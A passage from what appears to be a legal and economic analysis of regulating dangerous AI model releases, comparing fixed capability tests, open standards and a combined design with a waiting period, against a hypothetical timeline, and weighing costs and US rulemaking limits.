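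| December | Developers are still paying to run Test A | The agency may be suing over a release, with no ruling yet | Developers are running Test B |

The precise rule works well until July, then makes both dangerous releases legal. If Test A had become too easy, so that every new model broke into all 100 networks, the same rule would have kept harmless models off the market. A precise rule that helps with only five models before it fails also loses $7.5 million, based on the figures in the earlier illustration of Kaplow's theory.

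The open standard never goes out of date, but it is weakest when the other approaches work best. In March, a developer could pick an easy test and release a model that Test A would have stopped. In August, a careless developer could keep using Test A and argue that this was reasonable because everyone had relied on it two months earlier. The agency could sue, but the FTC's case against Amazon took 27 months to settle.

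The combined design stops the October model but may miss the August one, which arrives after the agency has suspended Test A and before it has listed Test B. A waiting period like Amodei's could prevent this. If developers had to wait up to 60 days for a new test whenever none was in force, the August model would have waited 31 days and then failed Test B. Any harmless model due in those weeks would also have had to wait.

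The result also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Without the evaluator's report, Test A would have stayed on the list until it expired on 30 September. The October model would then have faced only the open standard, which is better than giving it legal cover but much worse than a working test. The words "reason to know" remove protection from a developer that has seen its own teams of agents beat the test, but they could also tempt developers not to look. A separate duty to try new methods of attack and send the agency the results would reduce that temptation.

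Replacing tests this often makes economic sense only if each replacement is cheap. With the same saving of $500,000 per model, a test that covers five models saves $2.5 million, so choosing and listing it must cost less than that. An agency could stay below that limit by adopting tests that developers and evaluators had already built, but probably not if every change required a full cost-benefit analysis and led to a lawsuit.

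An American agency could not easily give itself such a procedure. A listing that changes companies' legal duties would normally need full notice and comment. The agency could not avoid this by requiring "the latest version" of an outside body's test, because federal publication rules require it to adopt a particular edition and act again to adopt a newer one. Congress would have to authorise the two-week comment period, set a similarly short deadline for developers to challenge a new test in court, and fund engineers who could tell within 14 days whether a test had stopped working.
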